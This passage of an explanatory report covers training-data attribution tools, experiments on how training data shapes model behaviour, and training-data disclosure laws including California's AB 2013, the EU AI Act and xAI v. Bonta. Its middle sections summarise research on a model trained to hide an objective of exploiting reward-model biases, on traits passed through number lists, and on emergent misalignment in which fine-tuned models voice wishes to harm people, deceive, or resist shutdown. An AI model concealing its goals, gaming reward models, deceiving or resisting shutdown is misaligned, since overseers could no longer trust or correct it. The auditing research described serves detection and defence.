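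### Matching text is not a cause

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, has the simpler task of finding training passages that match a model's output word for word. It searches the trillions of tokens used to train the institute's OLMo language models, all of which the institute has published. The search takes only seconds because it uses a prepared index and computes no gradients. A user can click on a highlighted phrase to read the documents that contain it.

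A match proves that the phrase was in the training data, which the tool searches, but not that the matching document caused the output. The phrase might occur in thousands of other documents, or the model might have composed it from general patterns and would have written it without that document. The tool's developers warn users not to interpret matches as causes or as evidence that the output is true. The tool can also miss a cause, since a model may have learned a claim from a paraphrase or translation that shares no long phrase with its answer.

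The training text that states a fact can differ from the text that most influences a model to produce it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Chang and colleagues searched 160 billion tokens of training data for the sources of facts that an 8-billion-parameter model had produced. An ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, while a gradient-based method was better at finding passages that, after a little further training on them, made the model more likely to produce it. For the wrong medical answer, a word-for-word match might therefore lead to a forum post that contains the same mistake, even though different text did the most to produce the answer.

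### Closed models

Most of these experiments used models that the researchers had built or whose parameters anyone can download. Many widely used chatbots are closed, meaning the public can use them but cannot inspect their parameters or training data. This limits the tests an outsider can run.

| Test | What the tester needs | Can an outsider run it on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the input and compare outputs | Access to the model's answers | Yes |
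| Check whether the reasoning mentions a hint | The full text of the reasoning | Only if the company shows it |
| Scramble parameters, trace circuits or alter features | The parameters | No |
| Retrain on subsets of the data | The data, the training code and a great deal of computing power | No |
| Search the training data for matching text | The data | No |

Editing the input is a good test of whether an explanation is faithful for the questions and model version tested, but the result is harder to apply to other questions or versions. A researcher can delete a planted hint because it is a single sentence, whereas a patient's worry may run through a whole conversation. Companies also update their models, sometimes without changing the name, so last year's result may not describe the system in use today.

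Editing inputs cannot test an explanation that refers to training data. If a company says a chatbot's wrong answer came from an outdated textbook, a retraining experiment could check this, but only the company could run it. The company could publish a high datamodeling score as evidence that its attributions are accurate, but even an honestly reported score could be high when the real source of the answer was in a collection that every retrained model had learned from and the company had never listed.

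## Experiments on what training data reveals about behaviour

If a company published every document it had used to train a model, a novelist could search for her book, but it is less clear what anyone could learn about the model's behaviour. Researchers study this by choosing the training data themselves and observing the resulting model. In these experiments, training data has helped investigators who could search it and also examine the model, but people who only read the data have mostly been poor at predicting its effects.

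### The auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective that it would not disclose, then challenged four teams to find it. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, programs that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. Reward models have biases that a chatbot can exploit to raise its scores.

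*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build such a model. The researchers first train it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for needless decimal places or for a film recommendation at the end of an answer. They then train it to exploit most of these biases, and finally to conceal that it does so. The trained model also exploited five biases that they had left out of the later stages, which suggests that it had learned a general objective, not just a list of habits.

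Three of the four teams found the objective. According to the United Nations University's *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives*, the team that failed could only prompt the model and read its replies, without access to its training data or internal workings. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's internal activity into recognisable features. These features led them to the training documents about reward-model biases. Searching the training data by meaning sometimes turned up similar evidence, but sometimes failed.

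This result favours disclosure, but it does not show how much the training data contributed, because the fourth team also lacked access to the model's internals. With only four teams, differences in skill could also have affected the result. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes how Anthropic later replayed the game many times with AI agents. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled many agents' findings did so in 42%. Searching the training data and examining the model's internals were both key to finding it. Anthropic had developed the agents on the same game, however, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

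The game also favoured data access because the training data included documents that described the biases in plain English. An investigator who opened the right one could read much of the answer. A real company's data might contain nothing so explicit.

### A preference passed on through numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can acquire a preference from data that never mentions it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with this procedure:

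1. Tell a model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and the separators between them.
3. Fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. They also found it in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, but only for four animals. Nief and colleagues got it to work for several more, including wolves. Before fine-tuning, the Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After fine-tuning on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it did so in 50.4% when the fine-tuning and the test both used Qwen's default system prompt, and in 95.7% when both used a ChatGPT prompt. When the two prompts differed, the effect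 mostly disappeared:

| System prompt during fine-tuning | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt | Tested with no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| None | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

These results come from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. The effect was weaker when the additional set was very small or very large, and it vanished when Nief and colleagues adjusted all the model's parameters. They found no effect for dolphins, and none in Meta's Llama 3.1. They conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. That conclusion may be too strong. OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, but *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes it as adjusting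 all the parameters. If that is right, the GPT results are a counterexample.

Other tests find subtler traces of the teacher's trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) measured how students represented images internally, and 53 of 56 had shifted towards their teacher's trait. For owls and the colour crimson, the shift was about as large when the teacher hated the trait as when it loved it. But students of teachers that hated crimson named it their favourite colour only 3% of the time, compared with 65% for students of teachers that loved it. An auditor who only asked about favourites would have missed the change in students whose teachers hated crimson.

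Nobody could detect a love of wolves by reading these lists of numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers destroys the effect, and argues that the teacher and student must start from the same parameters. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when both come from the same model. The same file could therefore change one model and have no effect on another.

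Students acquire the trait because of the teacher's internal state when it writes the numbers. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), researchers gave a teacher the usual instruction to have a trait, but removed one pattern from its internal activity while it generated the data. Students trained on that data acquired almost none of the trait. When a developer trains on text from another model, disclosing which model wrote it and under what instructions may therefore be more informative than disclosing the text itself.

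Automatic screening of the data's contents fails for the same reason. In *From Data to Behavior* (2026), fine-tuning raised one model's rate of favouring pandas to 63.4%. Screening by keyword and by meaning had put the risk at zero. A method that fed summaries of the data into the model's internal activity predicted a rate of 23.2%, which was far too low but still gave a warning.

### Insecure code and broad misconduct

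Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security flaws. The model then sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world when asked about unrelated subjects. A version they fine-tuned on secure code did not. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

How often emergent misalignment appears depends on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the best-known figure, about 20% of answers, comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions Betley's group had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

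Schreiber and Goldstein then ran a much larger replication. They fine-tuned each model once on insecure code and once on secure code, using 5,400 examples, and had it complete 240 neutral sentences. One sentence was about what the speaker would do to someone who had betrayed their trust. DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that the speaker would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun.

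The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, whose rate of deception rose by 23 percentage points. Of 12 open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs. Three others showed it in one run. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* also used secure code as a control and found a decline in all four models it tested. The two open models among them had 235 billion and 397 billion parameters, which fits the idea that large models are more susceptible.

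Even in a susceptible model, the outcome depends on much more than the contents of the dataset:

- **Length of training.** In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code after 8 of 40 steps, with no significant misalignment. The misalignment came later.
- **Format.** Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content the same. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average.
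- **Length of the answers.** *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few well-behaved examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely because the examples differed in length.
- **The test prompt.** In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations passed the standard tests. When a system prompt mentioned coding, they gave misaligned answers, and did so more often the more insecure code the mixture had contained.

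According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a single misalignment rate also depends on the judge and the threshold used to score the answers, and it can conflate a loss of ability with a change in conduct. The core finding has held up in several replications with secure code as a control, but 20% is not a reliable general rate.

Unlike the lists of numbers, this dataset contains security flaws that a programmer would notice, and she might reasonably reject the data for that reason alone. But she could not tell from the code whether a model trained on it would become violent in conversation, because the same examples have that effect on some models and not on others.

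### Predicting effects before training

Some side effects come from data that looks ordinary. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built an automatic search for such datasets. It generates sets of about 150 questions and answers, fine-tunes a small model on each, and looks for sets that seem natural but cause one of eight unrelated behaviours. The search found 6,575 such sets. One consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised. Ye and colleagues counted a behaviour only if it appeared more often than the model's normal variation before fine-tuning could explain. They also tried the datasets on five other models, and 72% worked on all five.

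They then asked machine learning researchers to read 64 of the datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours each would cause. The 21 who passed an attention check chose correctly in 63% of trials. Guessing would have scored 50%, because most datasets caused several of the behaviours. When only the behaviour that the search had aimed for counted as correct, the researchers scored 21%, against 12.5% for guessing. A leading AI model scored 86% and 57% on the same two measures. Much of the gap between its two scores came from trials where it answered "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the datasets happened to cause.

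The researchers spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset and might have done better with more time. Ye and colleagues had also chosen the datasets partly because they were hard to predict, so the 63% figure does not estimate how well experts would do on ordinary data.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked forecasters to estimate the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would increase a fault, such as flattery or deception, by more than harmless data does. The researchers scored forecasters by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case where the fault increased gets a higher estimate than one where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5, and leading AI models that read 100 examples from the dataset scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

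A more elaborate system scored 0.80. An AI agent searched the whole dataset for corrupting patterns, and a statistical formula combined the agent's ratings with how often the model already showed the fault and how often the fault had appeared in earlier fine-tuning experiments. This system predicted best, but it needed records of how other datasets had affected other models, which a published dataset would not include. It also predicted answers to multiple-choice questions, and when Chen and colleagues used its warnings to remove examples from real training data, the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

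These results seem to conflict with the AI model's 86% in Ye and colleagues' study, probably because the tasks differed. The earlier task revealed that each dataset had an effect, so the model only had to identify which one. In Chen and colleagues' test cases, the fault increased only about 22% of the time, and the hard part was telling when.

Having the model as well as the data makes some predictions easier. Li and colleagues compared a model's internal activity on test prompts with its average activity on the harmful training examples, all before fine-tuning. Their measure of distance was

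d = 1 − cos(p, c),

where p is the activity for a test prompt, c is the average for the training prompts, and the cosine is 1 when the two patterns point in the same direction. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the worse the model's answer after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This tells an investigator which prompts are most at risk once she knows that the data is harmful. It does not identify harmful data in the first place.

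### Whether the results carry over to ordinary training

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small datasets that researchers designed to have an effect. Commercial developers mix data from many sources, which could dilute an effect or hide it the way the harmless conversations did in *Conditional misalignment*. Fine-tuning the same model again on some of Ye and colleagues' datasets did not even produce the same effect.

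The way researchers implant a behaviour also affects how easily others can find it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and had an AI investigator examine them without the training data. They trained some models on documents that described the behaviour and others on conversations that demonstrated it. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on the models trained on documents, but the tool helped much less on those trained on conversations. The model in the auditing game had also learned from descriptive documents, so its behaviour may have been easier to find than an unintended fault in a commercial model.

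Ordinary training also provides some evidence. Ye and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic found, after deploying Claude Opus 4.7, that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made the model more dishonest. Anthropic evidently had not foreseen this, despite having complete access to its own data. The finding helped it improve the next version's training.

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for unintended habits in commercial and open models. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Their program searched for prompts that triggered such failures and found some for every model they tested. Because the program kept the prompts that were best at triggering failures, its success rates do not show how often ordinary users would encounter them.

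For the commercial models, Murray and colleagues could only guess at the cause. But the developers of Tülu 3, an open model, have released all the data from its later training, so a second program could start from a failure and search the data for a pattern that might explain it, such as a type of question that nearly always came with the same type of answer. Murray and colleagues also tested whether such patterns were the cause by removing data. Unlike training-data attribution methods that score individual examples, this approach searches for patterns across many examples, each of which may be unremarkable.

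*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) reports that tools for examining a model's internals can also reveal unwanted lessons, such as flattery, in existing records of which answers people prefer. Tracing a known fault to its source therefore seems to transfer to ordinary training better than predicting faults from the data does. It still depends on someone noticing the fault and on access to both the data and the model.

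### Representative data and biased models

A reader with the full data could at least count who is in it. But a dataset that represents the population accurately is neither sufficient nor necessary for an unbiased model, meaning one whose estimates are right on average for each group.

Suppose 90% of a bank's borrowers are long-term residents, of whom 12% default, and 10% are recent immigrants, of whom 2% default. A representative sample of 1,000 borrowers contains 108 defaults by residents and 2 by immigrants. A model with a single parameter, the overall default rate, would estimate that rate as 110 ÷ 1,000 = 11% and apply it to everyone. Even though the sample is representative, the model would overstate the immigrants' risk more than fivefold.

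Now suppose the bank uses data on 500 residents and 500 immigrants to train a model that learns a separate rate for each group. Immigrants are heavily over-represented, but the model learns rates of 60 ÷ 500 = 12% for residents and 10 ÷ 500 = 2% for immigrants, both correct. It would have learned the same rates from the representative sample. So even if the bank published accurate figures on who was in its data, an immigrant it had refused still could not tell whether the model had overstated her risk.

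## What disclosure laws require and what their aims would need

An immigrant whom the bank had refused would learn nothing about its training data from either of the two main disclosure laws. California's AB 2013 covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, video or sound, and Article 53 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models. A loan model is neither. Other articles of the AI Act require "sufficiently representative" data for high-risk systems such as credit scoring, and oblige the developer to tell the bank about that data, but not the applicant. (The Digital Omnibus postponed those duties to December 2027.)

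Both laws require a public account of the training data for chatbots and image generators, but most of what people want from it would take more detail than either law requires.

### From datasheets to statutes

Researchers came up with the idea of a standard document about a dataset. Timnit Gebru and colleagues took it from electronics, where a component comes with a sheet describing its properties and recommended uses. Their *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) lists questions for a dataset's creators about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and which uses it suits. *The Dataset Nutrition Label*, by Sarah Holland and colleagues, appeared the same year and condensed similar information into a label so that developers could notice incomplete or biased data before training on it.

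Both proposals were mainly for people deciding whether to use a dataset, who can usually open the files and compare them with the description. The laws require the same kind of document, but its readers are members of the public, and the developer keeps the files.

### California's twelve topics

AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers must post documentation on their websites for any generative system they have released to Californians since the start of 2022, including free ones, and again before each substantial update. The law counts testing, validation and fine-tuning as training. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), an archived copy of the statute, gives twelve topics that the "high-level summary" must cover:

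1. The sources or owners of the datasets
2. How the datasets further the system's purpose
3. How many data points they contain, in general ranges if the developer prefers
4. What types of data points they contain
5. Whether they include anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. Whether they include personal information
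8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. Whether the developer cleaned or modified them, and for what purpose
10. When the data was collected, and whether collection continues
11. When the developer first used the datasets
12. Whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning artificial data generated from real examples

A developer could answer each of five of these items (5 to 8 and 12) with one word. The statute does not define "dataset" or "data point", so one company might count a novel as one data point while another counts each of its sentences. Systems used only for security or for flying aircraft are exempt, as are defence systems available only to federal bodies.

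The statute doesn't state its purpose either. xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a court filing by the maker of the chatbot Grok, quotes a California Senate analysis that gives two aims, transparency for consumers and help in identifying and reducing bias. The second aim is ambitious for a disclosure document. In the experiments on side effects of training data, even researchers who could read the whole dataset were poor at predicting its effect on a model.

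### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. Under Recital 107, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to exercise and enforce their rights. The recital also calls for the summary to be broad in scope but not technically detailed, with due regard for trade secrets. For example, a provider might name its main data collections and describe the rest in words.

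The European Commission published the official template in July 2025. It has three parts:

- General information covers the provider, the model, the types of content and the amount of each. For text, the provider ticks one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion.
- The list of data sources covers public datasets, licensed and other private datasets, pages collected from the web, users' data and synthetic data. For web pages, the provider must name the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content it took from them. Smaller companies may name fewer.
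- The part on data processing covers how the provider respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

The upper end of the middle range for text is 10,000 times its lower end. The list of domains is more informative. A newspaper with a large website could probably find its domain on the list, but a novelist with a small website probably could not. If someone had posted a pirated copy of her book on a listed site, she could not tell from the domain name alone whether the provider had collected that page.

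The duty applies to models that providers put on the market on or after August 2, 2025. Providers of older models have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It checks whether a provider has filled in the template properly. Under Recital 108, it should monitor compliance without assessing the training data work by work. A summary can therefore pass the official check without anyone having compared it with the data.

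### What different kinds of disclosure can answer

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, by a group at Stanford University, sorts disclosures into levels by what the developer provides. Two levels consist of documents, and three give some access to the data itself.

| Level | What the developer provides | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Description (1a) | Sources, size, types of content, processing, and whether personal or copyrighted material is present | Whether a particular item is present |
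| Supply chain (1b) | How it collected the data, with what consent and licences, from which vendors, and how it paid the workers | What the data contains |
| Membership query (2a) | A yes or no answer on whether a given document is present | What else is present |
| Sample (2b) | Part of the data, or the prompts that generated it | Whether an item outside the sample is present |
| Full access (2c) | All the data from one or more stages of development | How the developer obtained it |

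A higher level of disclosure does not always include the ones below it. If a developer released a random 1% of its training documents, a novelist whose book appeared once in the data would have a 1% chance of finding it in the sample. With a membership query, she could find out immediately whether her book was used, but the query would be of little help to someone studying the dataset as a whole. Full access lets a reader work out the description, answer any membership query and draw any sample. It would still not reveal whether the people in the data had agreed to its use, since a text file need not record that.

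A membership query also needs a definition of a match. The simplest method is to search for a run of identical words, but this would miss a translation or a close paraphrase. Allowing looser matches would catch these, but could also count a book as present because a review quoted a few lines.

### Three aims and the disclosure each would need

The paper then identifies the minimum level needed for each aim people have for disclosure and compares it with what the law provides. It calls any shortfall the specification gap. Three of these aims show how large the gap can be.

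| Aim | Minimum level | AB 2013 | EU template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn whether a developer used one's own data | Membership query | Whether any personal information is present | Whether the provider used its users' data, and its main other sources |
| Judge how representative the data is | Sample or full access | Types and approximate number of data points | Broad size ranges and a general description |
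| Protect a particular copyrighted work | Membership query | Whether any copyrighted material is present | Main datasets and largest domains |

Suppose a patient once described her illness on a public forum and wants to know whether a developer trained a chatbot on the post. Under AB 2013, she can learn that the datasets include personal information, which is true of almost any large collection of web text. According to the paper, no current policy requires developers to answer such a question, called a membership query. That is slightly too strong for personal data in Europe, where Article 15 of the GDPR lets a person ask a company to confirm whether it is processing data about her. But a developer may reply that it cannot identify her in trillions of tokens of scraped text, and the right does not cover a novel that contains no personal data about its author.

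For representativeness, no description is enough. An auditor might want to know how much of a chatbot's medical text is about children. If the true share is 2%, a random sample of n documents will usually give an estimate within about

1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ n)

of it. With 1,000 documents, the estimate would usually fall between 1.1% and 2.9%, and with 10,000 between 1.7% and 2.3%. The auditor therefore doesn't need the full dataset, and a developer could provide 10,000 documents under a confidentiality agreement. But they must be a random selection. A few examples picked to show what the data looks like would also count as a sample under the paper's definition, and they would say nothing about the share. Even an accurate figure would reveal only who or what was in the data, which, as the bank example showed, is a poor guide to whether the model treats people correctly.

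The gap matters most for copyright, because the EU's summary is intended partly for copyright holders. Copyright exists from the moment someone creates a work, so almost any model trained on web pages has used copyrighted material. A truthful "yes" to AB 2013's fifth topic therefore provides almost no information. The EU's list of sources can give a rights holder something to investigate, particularly if it names a collection known to contain pirated books. But to establish that a developer used her novel, a novelist would need an answer about that novel, and the paper notes that someone with access to the training data would have to check the answer. Even then, she might have no claim in the United States if a court decides that the training was fair use.

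The gap between what disclosure laws require and what their aims need is wider for some aims than for others. To learn whether a model's training data includes personal information, a person needs only a description of the data, which AB 2013 requires.

### Who would enforce the laws

AB 2013 has no penalties of its own and doesn't assign enforcement to an agency. It would likely be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, under which the state's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that California's justice department has asked for money to monitor and enforce the disclosure duty.

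Private parties have little reason to enforce the disclosure requirement themselves. A novelist, for example, would do better to sue for copyright infringement. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* explains that under the Unfair Competition Law, she would have to show that she lost money because the developer failed to disclose its training data, which is harder than showing that she lost money because the developer copied her book. If she won, she could get an injunction or restitution but no civil penalty.

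Developers also have a financial incentive to be vague. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books cost it $1.5 billion. A company in a similar position that described its sources precisely could invite claims on that scale, while a vague summary risks a penalty of $2,500 per violation. This comparison leaves out the possibility that a court might count many violations, and any other liabilities that a false statement could bring.

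The paper's enforcement gap also includes the difficulty of checking whether a summary is true. An official can easily see that a company has posted nothing, but to discover that a summary omits a source, the official would need access to the data, a complaint from someone who knows about the source, or a technical test.

### The comparison with food labels

Supporters of disclosure often compare it to food labelling. Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* defends AB 2013 as the functional equivalent of an ingredient label, and Holland and colleagues named their proposal after food labels. The Stanford group used the comparison as a warning, examining how well food labels have worked in the United States.

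In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples of products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A or C content. The FDA later stopped random sampling, as did the Department of Agriculture. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Consumers cannot sue under the federal labelling rules, but a competitor can sue over deceptive claims, as the juice maker POM Wonderful did when Coca-Cola sold a drink as pomegranate juice. These figures show what can happen when officials do not check labels, but they are old and the paper reports stricter enforcement in Mexico, so they do not show that labelling is bound to fail.

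Food labels are much easier to check than training-data summaries. The FDA could find the errors because anyone can buy a carton of juice and measure its vitamin C. Food regulators gave up a check that was possible but expensive. There is not yet a comparable way to get a list of a chatbot's training data by analysing the chatbot alone.

An ingredient label also gives more detail than AB 2013 requires. American food companies must list ingredients in descending order of weight, so shoppers can check whether a product contains sesame or whether sugar comes first. AB 2013 requires neither the proportions of the sources nor a complete list of their contents. A summary that says only that the data includes "copyrighted material" doesn't tell a novelist whether her book is in it.

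Even an accurate label may fail to change what companies do, which the paper calls the impact gap. When the United States began to require sesame on labels, more companies reported it as an ingredient, because they were less likely to be penalized for reporting too much than too little. A developer could declare that its data may contain copyrighted and personal information and change nothing else. People also need an alternative if they object to what a label discloses. Shoppers can often buy food without sesame, but if every good chatbot has learned from copyrighted text, someone who objects can only stop using them. Because a long list of sources may be too much for most people to absorb, the paper recommends writing disclosures for journalists, researchers and charities that can interpret them for everyone else.

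The comparison holds best for this last point. A label can be useful even if few shoppers read it, as long as someone does and the manufacturer knows it. For training-data disclosure to work the same way, companies would need to publish summaries in a standard form that researchers could compare. The EU has a standard form, while AB 2013 lets each developer choose its own.

### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The company had posted a brief, general statement as a precaution, but it feared that the state would demand more. On January 16, 2026, it asked the court for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the state from enforcing the law against it while the case continued.

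One of xAI's claims was that the law takes private property, which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids without compensation. The Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can be property, and in its motion xAI claimed as secrets the sources and sizes of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them. It gave the example of legal text, where many developers would collect court opinions from the courts' own websites, but one that also used a less obvious source, such as the legal website Justia, might get a better model. A rival that learned of the source could copy it the same day.

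xAI argued that the state was violating the First Amendment by compelling it to speak. It also argued that the law was too vague, since a company that doesn't know how general a "high-level" summary may be will disclose too much in order to be safe. Finally, it argued that the law benefits only competitors, because consumers want to know how well a model works and have little use for technical details about data.

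Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thought that xAI's property claim depended on how much detail the state would require. OpenAI and Anthropic had posted general summaries. If California accepted those, xAI would have to explain why a similar summary would reveal its secrets but not theirs. Sokhansanj thought the law's reach back to 2022 helped xAI's claim somewhat, because a property claim is stronger if the owner had good reason to expect secrecy when it developed the information. xAI released Grok-1 and Grok-2 before the governor signed the law in September 2024, and Grok-3 and Grok-4 afterwards.

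California argues that buyers need accurate information to choose between products. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request for an injunction. Brittain (2026), in *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports that he did so because xAI had not shown it was likely to win. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator*, the judge accepted that training datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found xAI's description of its own datasets too abstract. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him on the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

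Bernal refused the injunction without ruling that the law is constitutional. The judge wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" (quoted in MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026), but an injunction requires a likelihood of prevailing.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Much of the argument there is about how strictly a court should test a law that compels a company to publish facts. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show a compelling interest and a rule tightly fitted to it. Bernal had treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied an intermediate test. California wants a more lenient test, which US courts use for factual and uncontroversial statements about products. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University,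 took California's side on this. Its brief, which Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises, argues that the law informs users and does not appear to burden xAI's speech unduly.

The choice of test could matter beyond training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for the company, now called SpaceXAI, could endanger other states' laws on AI safety disclosures. A ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage to those laws.

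xAI's opening brief, filed in May, attacked the state's reasons. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), the company argued that California had offered nothing in the lower court beyond "consumer curiosity", and that Bernal had speculated about better evidence the state might produce later. California replied in July that the summaries help people to compare systems and to work out where biases or limitations might come from. It also said that xAI had still not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. In September, xAI answered that even a partial list of sources could tell rivals what data to collect.

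The judges heard the case on November 18, 2026. According to Popular AI, which cites Reuters, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by November 28, and the disclosure duty applies in the meantime. The court is deciding only whether xAI should get temporary relief, so its ruling will not settle the main claims.

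California's two arguments are in tension. The state's best answer to the trade-secret claim is that a very general summary is enough, but the more general the summary, the harder it is to see how anyone could use it to compare systems or trace a bias. xAI has a similar difficulty, because it says the information is nearly useless to the public but valuable enough to guide a competitor. Both claims could be true, since a competitor has the staff and computing power to act on the information, but then researchers and journalists with technical skills could presumably use some of it too.

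One option is to give details to someone who must keep them confidential. Sokhansanj points out that SB 53, California's law on the safety of the most advanced models, lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish and keeps them out of the state's public reports. In CK's case, the EU's highest court likewise sent disputed trade secrets to a judge or regulator instead of to her. Confidential disclosure would suit an auditor who wanted to examine a random sample, but it would help an illustrator who wanted to know about her own drawings only if the regulator could answer her question.

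### Disclosure work by work

Some rights holders want developers to identify each work they used. The argument is that copyright protects particular works, so a list of categories cannot show whether a developer infringed anyone's rights. Authors have to guess whether their works were used, although the developer chose and copied the material.

In 2025, Britain's House of Lords voted for a measure that would have led to rules requiring AI developers to tell copyright owners how they had used their works. The government opposed it, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 became law without it. The Act instead required ministers to report on copyright and AI.

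Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced California's AB 412 in 2025. Unlike AB 2013, the bill as introduced would have required developers to document the copyrighted works they knew they had used and to give copyright owners a way to ask about their own works. The second requirement resembles a membership query.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that the information developers would need often does not exist. Copyright requires no registration, so there is no complete register of protected works, and a web page may not name its author or say who owns the photographs on it. A developer with billions of pages could not produce an accurate list of works and owners. The burden would also fall hardest on small developers, which have fewer lawyers and less money for the search.

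This is a strong objection to a complete public list, but a much weaker one to answering individual questions. A novelist who asks about her book can supply its text, so the developer only has to search for it and doesn't need to know who owns anything else in the data. OLMoTrace can already search training data for exact wording, but only because the Allen Institute kept the data and indexed it. A duty to answer such questions would therefore be most practical for future models, if developers knew of it before they began collecting data. Developers of older models may no longer have the exact data they used.

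Answering questions could also expose trade secrets, because a rival could submit a million web addresses and reconstruct much of the source list that xAI wants to protect. A law could reduce this risk by limiting the number of questions and requiring some evidence that the person asking owns the work. That evidence might be hard to provide for someone who had never registered her copyright.

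## Audits of what developers have published

Until developers have to answer questions about particular works, outsiders can judge only the general statements that companies publish. Two research groups have graded these statements. One, at Trinity College Dublin, compares public summaries with the EU's template. The other, based mainly at Stanford, scores companies on 100 questions about their models. Both find that a few developers, including several small open projects, disclose a good deal about their training data, while most of the best-known companies disclose little.

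### Turning a summary into a grade

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, broke the EU template down into 242 checks, which they call metrics. For example, the template has a single field for the provider's name and contact details, which they check separately. They had no finished summaries at first, so they imagined two, one that a company had completed in good faith and one in bad faith.

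Each metric belongs to one of six dimensions of quality. Four of these make up a transparency score and two make up a usefulness score.

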